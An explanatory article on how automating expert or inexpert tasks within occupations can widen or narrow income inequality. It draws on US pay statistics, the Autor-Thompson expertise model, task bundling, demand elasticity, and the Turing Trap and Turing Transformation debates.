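# How automating different tasks within occupations can raise or lower income inequality

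## Tasks, jobs and the measurement of inequality

Automation means a machine performs a task that a worker used to perform. It affects how much people produce and earn, and can make incomes more or less equal depending on whose work changes and how. Economists have studied this connection for about half a century, and artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed their interest because it can do parts of professional jobs that earlier machines could not.

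If workers lose pay when they lose tasks, automating the work of high earners such as doctors and lawyers tends to reduce income inequality, while automating the work of lower earners such as nurses and taxi drivers tends to increase it. But workers who lose tasks do not necessarily lose pay, and the effect on inequality also depends on who receives the money saved.

### Four occupations

Doctors in the United States had median pay of $275,930 a year in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons*, which also gives a median of $97,550 for registered nurses. The Bureau reports a median of $159,670 for lawyers. Its *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs* gives $42,100 for taxi drivers, including those who drive for ride-hailing apps. The median for all workers was $50,980.

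| Occupation | Median annual pay, May 2025 | Multiple of the all-worker median | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | $275,930 | 5.4 | 862,800 jobs (2025) |
| Lawyers | $159,670 | 3.1 | 754,500 employees (May 2025) |
| Registered nurses | $97,550 | 1.9 | 3.4 million employees (May 2025) |
| Taxi drivers | $42,100 | 0.8 | 204,200 jobs (2025) |

The employment figures are not quite comparable, because those for doctors and taxi drivers include the self-employed, while those for lawyers and nurses cover only employees. The figures for lawyers and nurses come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey of employers. The Bureau's *Lawyers*, which includes self-employed lawyers, gives 864,800 jobs in 2024.

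A bigger problem is that the pay figures all exclude the self-employed. Since 86 percent of taxi drivers are self-employed, the $42,100 figure covers only about one driver in seven. The figure for lawyers excludes partners in unincorporated firms, some of whom are presumably among the best-paid lawyers. "Annual pay" is also mostly a rate. For hourly workers, statisticians multiply the hourly wage by a standard year of 2,080 hours, so a driver who works half the week has the same "annual pay" as one who works full time at the same hourly wage.

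Nurses earn far less than doctors, but the median nurse earns almost twice as much as the median worker, so a raise for nurses would narrow some pay gaps and widen others. If every nurse got a 10 percent raise, the median doctor would earn 2.6 times as much as the median nurse, down from 2.8, while the median nurse would earn 2.5 times as much as the median taxi driver, up from 2.3. There are also far more nurses than doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers combined, so their pay has more effect on any national figure. The four occupations are useful examples, but they hold only about 3 percent of the 170.3 million American jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), so no change in their pay alone would transform the national distribution.

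### Why some work pays more

*The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (Autor, 2022) traces earnings largely to the tasks that workers can do and how scarce such workers are. A taxi ride home at three in the morning may be worth a great deal to the passenger, but almost anyone with a driving licence can provide it, so its usefulness alone does not determine the driver's pay. Expertise, the ability to do tasks that others cannot do without training, makes workers scarce. A new taxi driver typically trains for between one day and two weeks, while a new doctor spends four years in medical school after a first degree and then three to nine more in hospital training.

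The skill premium is the extra pay that skilled workers earn over less skilled ones, and economists usually explain it by supply and demand. In 1974, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described a race between technology, which keeps raising the demand for educated workers, and education, which keeps raising their supply. The premium grows when demand rises faster than supply. When American men could defer military service by enrolling in college during the Vietnam War, the supply of graduates surged and the premium fell.

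Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, writes the model down for two groups, skilled and unskilled workers, whose work firms can swap only imperfectly. If firms pay each group what its last member adds to output, his production equation implies:

skilled pay ÷ unskilled pay = [α ÷ (1 − α)] × (a ÷ b)^ρ × (S ÷ U)^(−1/σ)

Here S and U are the amounts of skilled and unskilled labour, a and b are the productivity of each, and α is the share of work activities that goes to skilled workers. σ measures how easily firms can substitute one group for the other, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ. The last factor represents supply. With an illustrative σ of 2, doubling the number of skilled workers per unskilled worker would cut the pay ratio by 29 percent. The other two factors represent demand. The pay ratio rises when more of the work goes to skilled workers or, if σ is above 1, when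 technology improves their productivity faster than that of unskilled workers.

Katz finds that the model fits long-run American wages up to about 2015, including most of the rise in inequality after 1980. For later years, it predicts a higher wage premium for graduates than the actual premium, which has been flat. Autor points out that the model also has a conceptual gap. In its usual form, technology only makes workers better at what they do and never replaces them, so no group can end up worse off. The model also doesn't explain why a given machine would favour educated workers, so economists had to examine the tasks within each job.

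### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A registered nurse assesses patients, records their histories, gives medicines, operates equipment and teaches families how to manage an illness, among other duties listed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses*. A lawyer advises clients, researches the law, negotiates with the other side, drafts contracts and argues in court. Each of these duties is a task, a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform. A task bundle is the set of tasks that one worker in an occupation must perform together. Machines rarely take over a whole bundle at once. In Autor's example of writing a research paper, computers took over the calculations, proofreading and distribution, while people still lead the team, form the hypotheses and write the argument.

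In the framework of *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), comparative advantage determines how tasks are assigned. Each task goes to the type of worker or machine that can do it most cheaply, given what each costs to employ. A new technology changes the assignment, and wages change with it.

The framework distinguishes automation from augmentation, which people often confuse. In automation, a machine performs the task, whereas augmentation gives workers a tool that makes them more productive at a task they still perform. A robot that drills is automation, and a better drill is augmentation. In medicine, software that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist to judge would be augmentation, but software that issued the report by itself would be automation.

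Automation does not necessarily hurt workers, nor does augmentation necessarily help them. Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours, and software takes over four hours of drafting. If the firm writes as many contracts as before, it needs 40 percent less of its lawyers' time. This fall in demand for workers whose tasks pass to machines is the displacement effect. But contracts now cost less to produce. If the firm lowers its price and clients order more, demand for labour recovers, which economists call the productivity effect. Clients would have to order two-thirds more contracts for the lawyers to work as many hours as before. They may instead spend the savings on something else, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note in their research review, *AI and jobs*, and the new work then appears in other industries, for other people.

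If the software instead only helps the lawyer to draft faster, and saves the same four hours, the calculation is the same. Acemoglu and his co-authors make the general point that a technology that augments workers in some of their tasks can lower their real wages if demand is inelastic, meaning that customers buy little more when the price falls. The two kinds of technology differ more clearly in their effect on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. In their model, automation always reduces the labour share, while augmentation can raise or lower it. New tasks for people, such as the design work that computer-aided drawing made possible, raise both wages and the labour share.

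Workers who lose tasks to automation compete for the tasks of people with similar skills, which spreads some of the wage loss to those people. For workers who stay in the occupation, the effect on inequality also depends on whether automation removes the expert part of the job or the easy part, because that determines who else can do the remaining work. Job counts may miss these effects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics observes that a technology can change the mix of tasks within an occupation without changing overall demand for the occupation.

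### Measures of inequality

Researchers measure pay inequality in several ways, and the choice of measure affects how much inequality they find. The 90-10 ratio is the wage at the 90th percentile (the level that only the top tenth of earners exceed) divided by the wage at the 10th. It is easy to interpret but does not reflect wage changes between those two points.

The Gini coefficient uses everybody's pay. It is the average difference in pay across all possible pairs of people, divided by twice the average pay. It is 0 if everyone earns the same and approaches 1, in a large population, if one person earns everything. The *Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs* page on Data USA, a site that presents American public statistics, gives a wage Gini of 0.392 for that occupation in 2024, compared with 0.474 for the whole workforce.

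A small raise for one person lowers the Gini coefficient if that person's percentile rank in the wage distribution, expressed as a fraction, is below (1 + Gini) ÷ 2, and increases it if their rank is above that. For a Gini of 0.474, the threshold is about the 74th percentile. A nurse earning the median nurse's wage very probably ranks higher, so a raise for nurses would probably increase national wage inequality slightly, even though it would narrow the pay gap between nurses and doctors.

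Measured inequality also depends on which people are compared. The median doctor earns 6.6 times as much as the median taxi driver, which is inequality between occupations. Inequality within an occupation can be about as large. Doctors at the 90th percentile earn $488,320 and those at the 10th earn $76,560, a ratio of 6.4. Specialty accounts for part of that gap, as the median pediatric surgeon earns $559,030 and the median general pediatrician $210,040. The same ratio is only 2.2 among taxi drivers on a payroll, and it was 2.0 among nurses in 2024. Similarly, most earnings inequality is among people with the same level of education, according to Autor.

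Inequality within an occupation and inequality between occupations can move in opposite directions. A tool that helps the weakest lawyers most will narrow the spread of pay among lawyers. If it also raises lawyers' average pay, it widens the pay gap between lawyers and taxi drivers. An experiment inside one law firm could detect only the narrowing.

Measures of wage inequality also do not measure how total income is divided between wages and capital income, such as profits, interest and rent. If every worker's pay fell by the same percentage and the money went to shareholders, the 90-10 ratio and the wage Gini would not change.

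### An invented example

In an invented example, four people earn $240,000, $150,000, $90,000 and $40,000. Four people are too few for meaningful percentiles, so the ratio of the highest earnings to the lowest replaces the 90-10 ratio.

| Case | Pay | Top-to-bottom ratio | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 240, 150, 90, 40 | 6.0 | 0.32 |
| 20 percent cut for the two highest-paid | 192, 120, 90, 40 | 4.8 | 0.27 |
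| 20 percent cut for the two lowest-paid | 240, 150, 72, 32 | 7.5 | 0.36 |

The same percentage cut makes pay more equal in one case and less equal in the other. The inequality measures agree here, but they don't always. For example, if the third person gets a 20 percent raise, from 90 to 108, the top-to-bottom ratio stays at 6 while the Gini coefficient drops to 0.30.

The calculation holds many things fixed, including who does which job. Suppose a tool makes the second job easier, so that its pay falls from 150 to 120 and the person earning 40 can now do it. Pay is then 192, 120, 120 and 90, and the ratio is 2.1 instead of the 4.8 in the table. But the tool may not be enough to let someone change jobs. Every American state requires doctors to hold a licence, and most require lawyers to have graduated from an accredited law school.

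Measures of income inequality also leave out prices. If lower pay for doctors reduces patients' bills, everyone else can buy more with their wages, and households that spend a large share of their income on care gain the most relative to their income. Cheaper taxi rides similarly help people who cannot afford a car.

The example also assumes that everyone keeps a job. If the person earning 40 loses their job, the ratio among the three remaining earners falls from 6 to 2.7. Inequality by that measure drops by more than half, even though one person now has no income.

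Finally, the pay cut for the two highest-paid workers frees $78,000, and the table does not show who gets it. This question already arises in the taxi trade. Ride-hailing drivers typically use their own cars, so their takings are partly a wage and partly a return on the vehicle, whereas the whole fare from a driverless car goes to the company that runs it. If the highest-paid person in the example owned the machine and collected all $78,000, that person's income would be $270,000 and the ratio would rise from 6 to 6.75, even though the machine had taken work only from the two people at the top.

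## Theory of expert and inexpert tasks

If a machine takes over the hardest part of a job, people with less training can do what remains, and competition from them pushes pay down. If the machine does the easy part, workers spend more time on work that few others can do. Autor and Thompson (2025) formally model this idea in *Expertise*, starting from Autor's earlier point that expertise earns a premium because it is scarce.

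An expert task requires more expertise than the average task in the same job, and an inexpert task requires less. The same task can be expert in one job and inexpert in another. *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay by Autor and Thompson, gives the example of proofreading, which is inexpert for a professor but expert for an editorial assistant. A program that proofreads could therefore raise the professor's pay and lower the assistant's.

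### The model step by step

The model ranks every task that needs training from 0 to 1 by difficulty, and places workers on the same scale by expertise. A worker with expertise e can do a task of rank t only if e is at least t, so someone at 0.7 can do everything that someone at 0.5 can do, and more. Each level has the same number of workers. Generic tasks, such as greeting customers, rank below 0. Anyone can do them, and the model assumes that machines cannot.

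An occupation's rank, j, is the rank of its hardest task before any automation. The occupation contains all the ranked tasks up to j, plus some generic tasks:

ranked tasks = j

generic tasks = θ × (1 − j)

all tasks, T = j + θ × (1 − j)

The constant θ, which is above 1, sets the amount of generic work. Machines take over the ranked tasks from the bottom up, and I marks how far they have got. Their share of the occupation's tasks is

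a = (the smaller of j and I) ÷ T

Task bundling enters as a strict rule: everyone in the occupation must do all the tasks that machines do not do, and a worker who cannot do one of them produces nothing. A worker can therefore enter occupation j only if

j ≤ the larger of e and I

In an occupation at 0.6 with a θ of 1.5 (the value used in the paper's illustrations), half of the tasks are ranked and half are generic. When I is 0.3, machines do a quarter of the tasks, and a newcomer still needs expertise of 0.6. When I is 0.59, machines do almost all the ranked tasks, but the requirement is still 0.6 because a person still has to do the hardest one. When I reaches 0.6, the requirement disappears and anyone can enter.

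Workers who meet the requirement all produce the same amount, however far they exceed it. With k units of capital each, and machines η times as productive as people, they produce

output per worker = [1 ÷ (1 − a)]^(1 − a) × (η × k ÷ a)^a

The outputs of all occupations, Y(j), combine into the economy's total output:

Y = [∫ Y(j)^((λ − 1)/λ) dj]^(λ/(λ − 1))

Here λ is the elasticity of demand for an occupation's output. If its price falls by 1 percent, buyers want about λ percent more of it. The model assumes that λ is above 1, so total spending on an occupation rises when its work becomes cheaper. If firms compete and minimise costs, the wage in occupation j is

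w(j) = [Y × (1 − a) ÷ L(j) × (r ÷ η)^(−a(λ − 1))]^(1/(λ − a(λ − 1)))

where L(j) is the number of workers in the occupation and r is the rental price of capital. Automation lowers the factor (1 − a), which is the displacement effect. The factor with r ÷ η represents the productivity effect, since cheap and productive machines raise the wage. These two effects also appear in older models. What is new here is that automation can change L(j) by removing the requirement that kept other workers out.

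### Why pay and employment move in opposite directions

In equilibrium, each worker with expertise above I takes the most demanding job they qualify for. Everyone else works in occupations that no longer need expertise, which all pay the same wage.

When automation reaches an occupation's hardest task, less expert workers enter until its wage falls to that common level. If the workforce of the occupation at 0.6 doubled at that point, its wage would fall by 24 percent under the wage equation with the paper's illustrative λ of 4. Employment in the occupation jumps. It then slowly declines, because occupations that lost their expertise requirement more recently are more productive and draw workers away.

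The same step of automation raises pay in every occupation further up the scale, because those occupations lose one of their easier tasks while their hardest task still keeps other people out. This result rests on the assumption that machines are productive enough for the productivity effect to outweigh the displacement effect. The common wage at the bottom also rises, because the output of each occupation makes the others more valuable. The rental price of capital, which is in fixed supply in the model, rises as well. Automation therefore always raises total output, but it always makes the people whose expertise has just become unnecessary worse off.

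The effect on employment is less symmetrical than short summaries of the theory suggest. In the formal model, an occupation that loses its easier tasks keeps the same number of workers, and its employment falls only relative to occupations that have just opened to more workers. In their verbal account, Autor and Thompson argue that higher requirements shrink the pool of qualified people. But in the model, workers qualify for an occupation if they can do its hardest task, and removing easier tasks doesn't change that requirement. Their empirical tests use the average expertise of an occupation's tasks as a proxy for the maximum, and the average does rise when easy tasks are removed.

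Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, offer a version that closes this gap. They argue that workers can often make up for weakness at one task with strength at another, so the hardest task should not decide everything. Their formula for the requirement is

R = [weighted average of (task requirement)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With ρ at 1 this is an ordinary average, and as ρ grows it approaches the maximum, which is the value for the hardest task. Suppose a job has three equally important tasks that take 2, 4 and 24 months to learn. The average is 10 months. If a machine takes over the 2-month task, the average rises to 14 months and the maximum stays at 24. If it takes over the 24-month task, the average falls to 3 months and the maximum to 4. Removing the expert task opens the job to more people under either rule, but removing the inexpert task shuts people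 out only if easier work used to help them qualify.

### How many tasks, and which ones

When tasks are bundled, workers at many skill levels do the same task, and automating it can help some of them and hurt others. Models that assign each task separately, such as the framework of Acemoglu and his co-authors, do not produce this split, because only one skill group does each task and automating it displaces only that group.

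Forecasts based on exposure usually count the tasks in an occupation that AI could do, and many treat a high count as a threat. Autor and Thompson (2026), in lecture slides also titled *Expertise*, compare two occupations that each lose a quarter of their tasks. Productivity rises in both. If the lost tasks were expert, employment rises and wages stay flat or fall. If they were inexpert, wages rise and employment stays flat or falls. The exposure score would be 25 percent in both cases. They also note that air traffic controllers, with median pay of $137,380, are highly exposed, while crossing guards, with median pay of $36,370, are not. This difference in exposure does not show that the controllers are in the weaker position.

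The number of tasks an occupation loses still matters. Autor and Thompson liken losing tasks to a fall in demand for labour, which lowers both pay and employment, and a change in expertise to a change in labour supply, which moves them in opposite directions. When an occupation loses many easy tasks, the smaller number of tasks pushes pay down while the higher expertise required pushes it up. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated how many more workers generative AI could qualify for each occupation and found large differences even between occupations with nearly identical exposure.

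### Four cases

The model describes what happens to pay within an occupation. The effect on inequality also depends on where the occupation stands in the pay scale, which gives four cases. These cases are an inference from the model, and Autor and Thompson do not set them out. They also depend on machines being able to take over hard tasks before easy ones. Autor and Thompson solve their model only for automation that starts with the easiest tasks and moves up, though they note that its structure allows any order.

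| Task removed | Incumbents | Entrants | Gap between occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert task, high-paid job | Lose some or all of their premium | Less trained workers move up and gain | Narrows |
| Inexpert task, high-paid job | Gain | Few, as the hard tasks remain | Widens |
| Expert task, low-paid job | Lose | People from worse-paid jobs, or without work, gain | Widens towards the top, may narrow at the bottom |
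| Inexpert task, low-paid job | Gain if they can do the remaining work | Few, and some people may no longer qualify | Narrows for those who keep the job |

Medicine could be an example of the first case. If AI can diagnose complex conditions, Autor and Thompson expect that doctors' pay may fall while nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) take on more of the work and earn more, provided the rules allow it. Workers outside medicine can gain too. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, when some workers move up, fewer remain in low-paid jobs, so pay there rises. Inequality narrows least at the very top, because few people fall just short of the expertise needed for the most demanding occupations, and lowering the requirement lets in only those few. Doctors' pay also might not fall if AI made them much more productive and few new workers entered the occupation.

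Senior software engineers illustrate the second case. AI writes their standard code and looks up syntax, leaving them more time to design systems, so their pay should rise. For junior engineers, writing working code is the expert task, so Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall, perhaps with more people entering the field. The same tool can thus widen the pay gap between two groups who share a job title, and average pay for "programmers" would not show it.

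Warehouse work may fit both low-paid cases in turn. Stock systems first took over the tracking and calculation, which left counting, lifting and shelving that almost anyone could do. In their test on American occupations, Autor and Thompson give the same explanation for why inventory clerks' pay fell as their numbers rose. Robots may now take over the lifting, and the remaining jobs could become more technical, better paid and scarcer.

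The measured pay gap can mislead in both low-paid cases. When automation removes an expert task, the job's pay falls, but newcomers who used to earn even less are better off. When it removes an inexpert task, the job's average wage rises partly because the people who could not do the harder work have left. If they end up in worse-paid jobs or out of work, they fall further behind top earners even as the occupation's average wage catches up.

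The grid does not cover the automation of a whole job. A driverless taxi, for example, leaves neither an easier driving job for less skilled people to enter nor a harder one for the best drivers to keep. The model excludes such cases by assuming that every occupation has generic tasks that machines cannot do. Autor and Thompson describe it as a framework for marginal automation, meaning the automation of some tasks at a time. They found exceptions in their own data, including telephone operators, whose occupation shrank dramatically.

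### Whether firms can split the bundle

Tasks stay bundled in one job only if something stops firms from giving the easy ones to cheaper workers. Autor and Thompson do not model this obstacle, but they suggest that communication is costly and that some tasks have to happen in the same place or at the same time. In their example, professionals file their own travel expense claims, although an assistant's time is cheaper, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

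Most existing jobs combine quite different tasks. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, grouped about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how workers divide their time among them. A single category took up more than half of workers' time in only 2 percent of occupations. This supports the idea that jobs today are bundles of different tasks, but firms might combine tasks differently once AI changes the costs.

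In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) models firms that can change which tasks each job includes. A job's wage reflects its most expert task, so adding easy tasks wastes expensive time. But splitting the tasks between people creates extra work, because each person who receives the work must reconstruct what came before. Automation splits a job if the machine has standardised interfaces, but can widen it if operating the machine takes knowledge that only the jobholder has. Gans also finds that keeping a profession's tasks together can save the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task, which would preserve the income gap.

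*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) analyzes a similar trade-off for a sequence of three tasks. The firm gives the first two to one worker because a highly paid specialist would otherwise sit idle during the hand-off. If AI took over the first task and a person only checked its work, that person's time would cost less, and the firm would have less reason to combine the tasks. The model does not predict whether jobs in general become broader or narrower.

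The grid may therefore apply more fully to some occupations than to others. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs by the cost of separating their tasks. In a weak bundle, AI takes over some tasks and the job narrows. In a strong bundle, the tasks cannot be reassigned separately, so the worker still does the whole job but performs better with AI. Autor and Thompson take a position between the two by assuming that a machine can take over one of a job's tasks but another worker cannot. If another worker could, a senior engineer would have handed the standard code to a junior before AI could write it, and automating it would do little for the senior's pay.

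Autor and Thompson also assume that workers can freely shift their time from the tasks they lose to the ones they keep. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) treats this flexibility as an assumption separate from bundling, and notes that very few models limit it.

### More than one kind of expertise

Autor and Thompson use a single scale of expertise to keep the mathematics manageable, even though it implies that a surgeon can do an electrician's job. They regard as essential only the hierarchy, in which experts can compete for less expert work but not the reverse. In support, they cite an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) that workers displaced from routine jobs mainly push down the wages of less educated workers.

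Even so, a worker's level of expertise does not fully determine which occupations they can enter. Hosseini and Lichtinger observe that it is far easier for a nurse to become a doctor than to become a lawyer, even if medicine and law demand similar expertise. In an extension of their model, they replace the single scale of expertise with estimated retraining times between every pair of occupations. In the four cases, entrants would then come mostly from neighbouring occupations. An easier path into medicine would raise nurses' pay directly, but would affect taxi drivers' pay only through a chain of other people's job changes.

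Freund and Mann drop the hierarchy and give each worker a separate skill for each task. If software takes over document processing, a lawyer who was especially good at it loses, while a colleague who is better with clients gains because client work now fills more of the job, even though both have the same occupation and the same exposure. The grid's entries for incumbents are therefore at best averages. In their model, people who stayed away from a job because they were bad at one of its tasks can also enter once that task is automated, even if most others found it easy. Automating an inexpert task could then attract newcomers, which is the opposite of what the expertise model suggests.

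### Elasticity of demand

The assumption that matters most for employment is that λ, the elasticity of demand for an occupation's output, is above 1. Hosseini and Lichtinger derive an approximation that shows its role. If g is the productivity gain and n is the number of newly qualified people who would take the job at its current pay, as a percentage of its workforce, then

percentage change in pay ≈ [(λ − 1) × g − n] ÷ (λ + ε)

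percentage change in employment ≈ ε × (percentage change in pay) + n

Here ε measures how strongly higher pay attracts workers who already qualify. The table applies the formula to an invented occupation with a productivity gain of 10 percent and an ε of 1. It includes an elasticity of 0.5, which both pairs of authors rule out by assumption.

| Pool of willing, qualified workers | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
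|---|---|---|
| Grows by 20 percent (expert task removed) | Pay −3.3%, employment +16.7% | Pay −16.7%, employment +3.3% |
| Does not change (inexpert task removed, hardest task sets the requirement) | Pay +3.3%, employment +3.3% | Pay −3.3%, employment −3.3% |
| Shrinks by 10 percent (inexpert task removed, average sets the requirement) | Pay +6.7%, employment −3.3% | Pay +3.3%, employment −6.7% |

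Removing an inexpert task helps incumbents under either rule if demand is elastic. If demand is inelastic, it helps them only when the requirement rises enough to keep other people out of the job. Otherwise, removing the task from a low-paid job would widen the gap between occupations instead of narrowing it.

Economists have no single value of λ to apply. Autor and Thompson use 4 in their illustrations. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite typical estimates of 1.4 to 2, but those measure how easily firms substitute skilled for unskilled labour, so they are weak evidence about the demand for specific services such as tax returns or taxi rides.

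Autor and Thompson acknowledge another plausible explanation for falling employment in occupations that have become more expert, such as accounting clerks. Once each clerk can handle many more accounts, customers may not want enough extra bookkeeping to keep all the clerks busy. This cannot happen in their model, because λ is above 1.

The two explanations have different implications for a clerk's pay. In the table, saturated demand on its own lowers both pay and employment. The average wage could then rise only if something else also changed. For example, if the lowest-paid clerks left, the average could rise even if nobody got a raise. If expertise has become scarcer, the clerks who stay earn more. Data on average pay and employment alone are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

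The prediction that employment rises when a job becomes easier also depends on how quickly newcomers arrive. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of exposure measures, Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026) found in job postings from 39 countries that automation that lowers the expertise a job requires predicts stagnant wages and job loss. The stagnant wages fit the model, but the job loss contradicts its prediction. Inelastic demand and slow entry would together produce both. With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a pool that grows by only 5 percent, pay in the invented occupation falls by 6.7 percent and employment by 1.7 percent.

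## Theory of AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them

Some economists want developers to build AI that assists workers rather than AI that replaces them, partly because they expect replacement to increase inequality. Others reply that the same machine often replaces one worker and assists another, so classifying it as one kind or the other does not show who gains.

### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could imitate a person so well that nobody could tell its answers from a person's. Many AI researchers have since made imitating people their goal. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that this goal leads to machines that replace workers and so weaken their bargaining power. A firm that cannot produce without a worker has to share its earnings with that worker, but it can refuse to if a machine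 can do the same work.

His argument depends on who controls knowledge. Most valuable knowledge used to exist only in people's heads, so employers could hire the people who had it but could not own the knowledge itself. According to the economic theory of incomplete contracts, whoever controls something that production requires can demand a higher income and a say in decisions. For example, a mechanic can do this if no one else knows how to repair an old machine. Once software contains the same know-how, a company can own, copy and sell it.

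The trap is partly political. A fully automated economy could produce great wealth, and a government could in principle share it out. But people whose work nobody needs would have little power to stop those in control from later ending the arrangement. Brynjolfsson compares this to free trade, where economists expected the winners to compensate the losers, but the winners mostly did not.

In "The Turing Trap", Erik Brynjolfsson argues that people remain indispensable and keep their bargaining power when AI augments them. He also expects augmentation to create more value than automation. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their herding, pottery and cart repair, for example, they would have had plenty of leisure but no modern medicine. But he thinks firms have too much incentive to automate. Replacing a person with a machine is simpler than redesigning a business, and American taxes favour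 automation by taxing wages more than capital. In 2021, the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

Brynjolfsson defines augmentation as technology that enables people to do things they never could before. This includes new tasks, not just better tools for tasks that workers already perform. The difference matters because a better tool for an old task can lower wages if demand is inelastic. He argues that augmentation has been the more important force, citing the more than tenfold growth in median wages since 1820. But firms were also automating throughout that period, so we cannot tell from wage growth alone how much each kind of technology contributed. He also concedes that most technologies both automate and augment.

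### Acemoglu's case for new tasks

Acemoglu reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of wages. In a 2023 article for the IMF, he and Simon Johnson distinguish output per worker from marginal productivity, the output that one more worker would add. Suppose ten people pack 1,000 boxes a day, then robots let two people pack the same number. Output per worker rises from 100 boxes to 500. But a third person might add almost nothing, so the firm has no reason to raise pay to attract one.

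Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate this with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the United States is $79,000 a year. The first gives instructions so complete that anyone with basic mechanical skills can follow them. Airlines would then stop paying for expertise they no longer need, and mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them.

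The second tool helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults. It makes their expertise more useful, but also lets novices compete for work that only experienced mechanics could do before. The third tool trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Almost nobody does that work yet, so the newcomers don't take work from other mechanics. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five types of technology and consider only the creation of new tasks unambiguously pro-worker.

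A pro-worker technology in this sense does not necessarily reduce inequality. New tasks help the people who can learn them. Acemoglu and colleagues note that much of the new work after 1980 was in professional, technical and managerial occupations, which were out of reach for most of the factory and office workers whom machines had displaced. Conversely, the first mechanics' tool, which they count as pure automation, could narrow some pay gaps because, as they acknowledge, it would probably open the job to people who would otherwise have taken lower-paid work.

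In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) shows theoretically that AI can increase inequality even when it makes low-skilled workers more productive at some tasks, if it creates no new tasks for them. This could happen, for example, when demand is inelastic. But he does not consider greater inequality inevitable. In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, Acemoglu (2026) argues that AI need not repeat the effects of earlier digital technology if developers turn away from excessive automation.

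### The Turing Transformation

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that AI built to imitate people can reduce inequality, because it may imitate a skill that few people have. Translation software replaces translators' core skill, but it lets people who speak only one language sell abroad. They cite a study of the online marketplace eBay in which machine translation increased exports by 17.5 percent. They expect navigation apps to similarly help people who want to drive taxis, and AI diagnosis to help nurses.

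Their formal model adapts one that Acemoglu published in 2021. A product requires equal amounts of two tasks, so output is the smaller of the two amounts:

Y = min(y₁, y₂)

Task 1 requires a rare skill, while anyone can do task 2. Each worker has two hours. A skilled worker can complete one unit of either task in an hour. Other workers can complete one unit of task 2 in an hour, but so little of task 1 that no firm would hire them to do both. Anyone can earn w an hour outside the industry. If the two tasks are split between different workers, or between a worker and a machine, a fraction b of the output is lost to poorer coordination. AI can do task 1 at a cost of c per unit.

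In an illustrative example with three workers, one of them skilled, w is 0.2, b is 0.35 and c is 0.3. Without AI, the skilled worker spends an hour on each task and produces 1 unit. If the skilled worker shared the tasks with an unskilled colleague, the pair would produce 2 × 0.65 = 1.3 units, leaving the firm 0.5 after it paid each of them the outside wage. The skilled worker alone leaves the firm 0.6 after it pays the outside wage, so firms hire only skilled workers. Skilled workers earn between 0.4 (the outside wage) and 1 (everything they produce) for the two hours, depending on how scarce they are. The other two workers earn 0.4 elsewhere.

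If AI does task 1, all three can spend both hours on task 2. When firms compete for them, each worker earns

pay = 2 × (1 − b) × (1 − c) = 2 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.91

| | Skilled worker | Each of the other two | Total pay | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | at most 1 | 0.4 | at most 1.8 | at most 2.5 |
| AI does task 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2.73 | 1 |

Agrawal and colleagues call this outcome a Turing Transformation. The AI automates the skilled worker's special task and augments everyone else by letting them use their existing skill in a better-paid industry.

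The gap disappears completely only if everyone switches to AI. A skilled worker who kept doing both tasks by hand would still produce 1, more than the 0.91 produced with AI. A firm that could mix the two methods would therefore give AI only to the other workers, and a small skill premium could survive.

In Acemoglu's original version, every worker is skilled. Pay with AI is still 0.91, but now there is nobody outside the industry who could benefit, and anyone who used to earn more than 0.91 loses. This is a simple example of the Turing Trap. The two versions have different results because they differ in how many people can do the remaining task but not the automated one. With these numbers, total pay rises if there are more than about 1.2 workers for each skilled worker, even if the skilled worker used to earn the full 1.

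The model also supports part of Brynjolfsson's concern about bargaining power, because AI can reduce pay even if no one uses it. If everyone is skilled, production yields 0.91 with AI and 1 without it, so firms have no good reason to switch. But if a firm could hire someone at the outside wage of 0.4 to work with the AI, it would keep 0.51. It would then refuse to pay a worker without AI more than 0.49, since that would leave it with less than 0.51. A worker who used to earn close to 1 could lose about half of that because the firm could switch to AI, even if it never did.

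The price of AI matters as much as what it can do. If a single company controls the AI and raises its price, c, to about 0.69, the pay of workers who use it falls back to the outside wage, at 0.65 × 0.31, or about 0.2 an hour. The company collects the 0.51 that each of them would have gained. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether AI's owners will have enough market power to do this.

Even at the lower price, the labour share can fall while wages become more equal. The three workers and the AI produce 3.9 units, of which 1.17 pays for the AI. Workers therefore receive 70 percent of the industry's output, whereas without AI they could receive all of it. Agrawal and colleagues thus have a good answer to the claim that automation must widen gaps between workers, but a weaker one to the claim that it shifts income towards owners.

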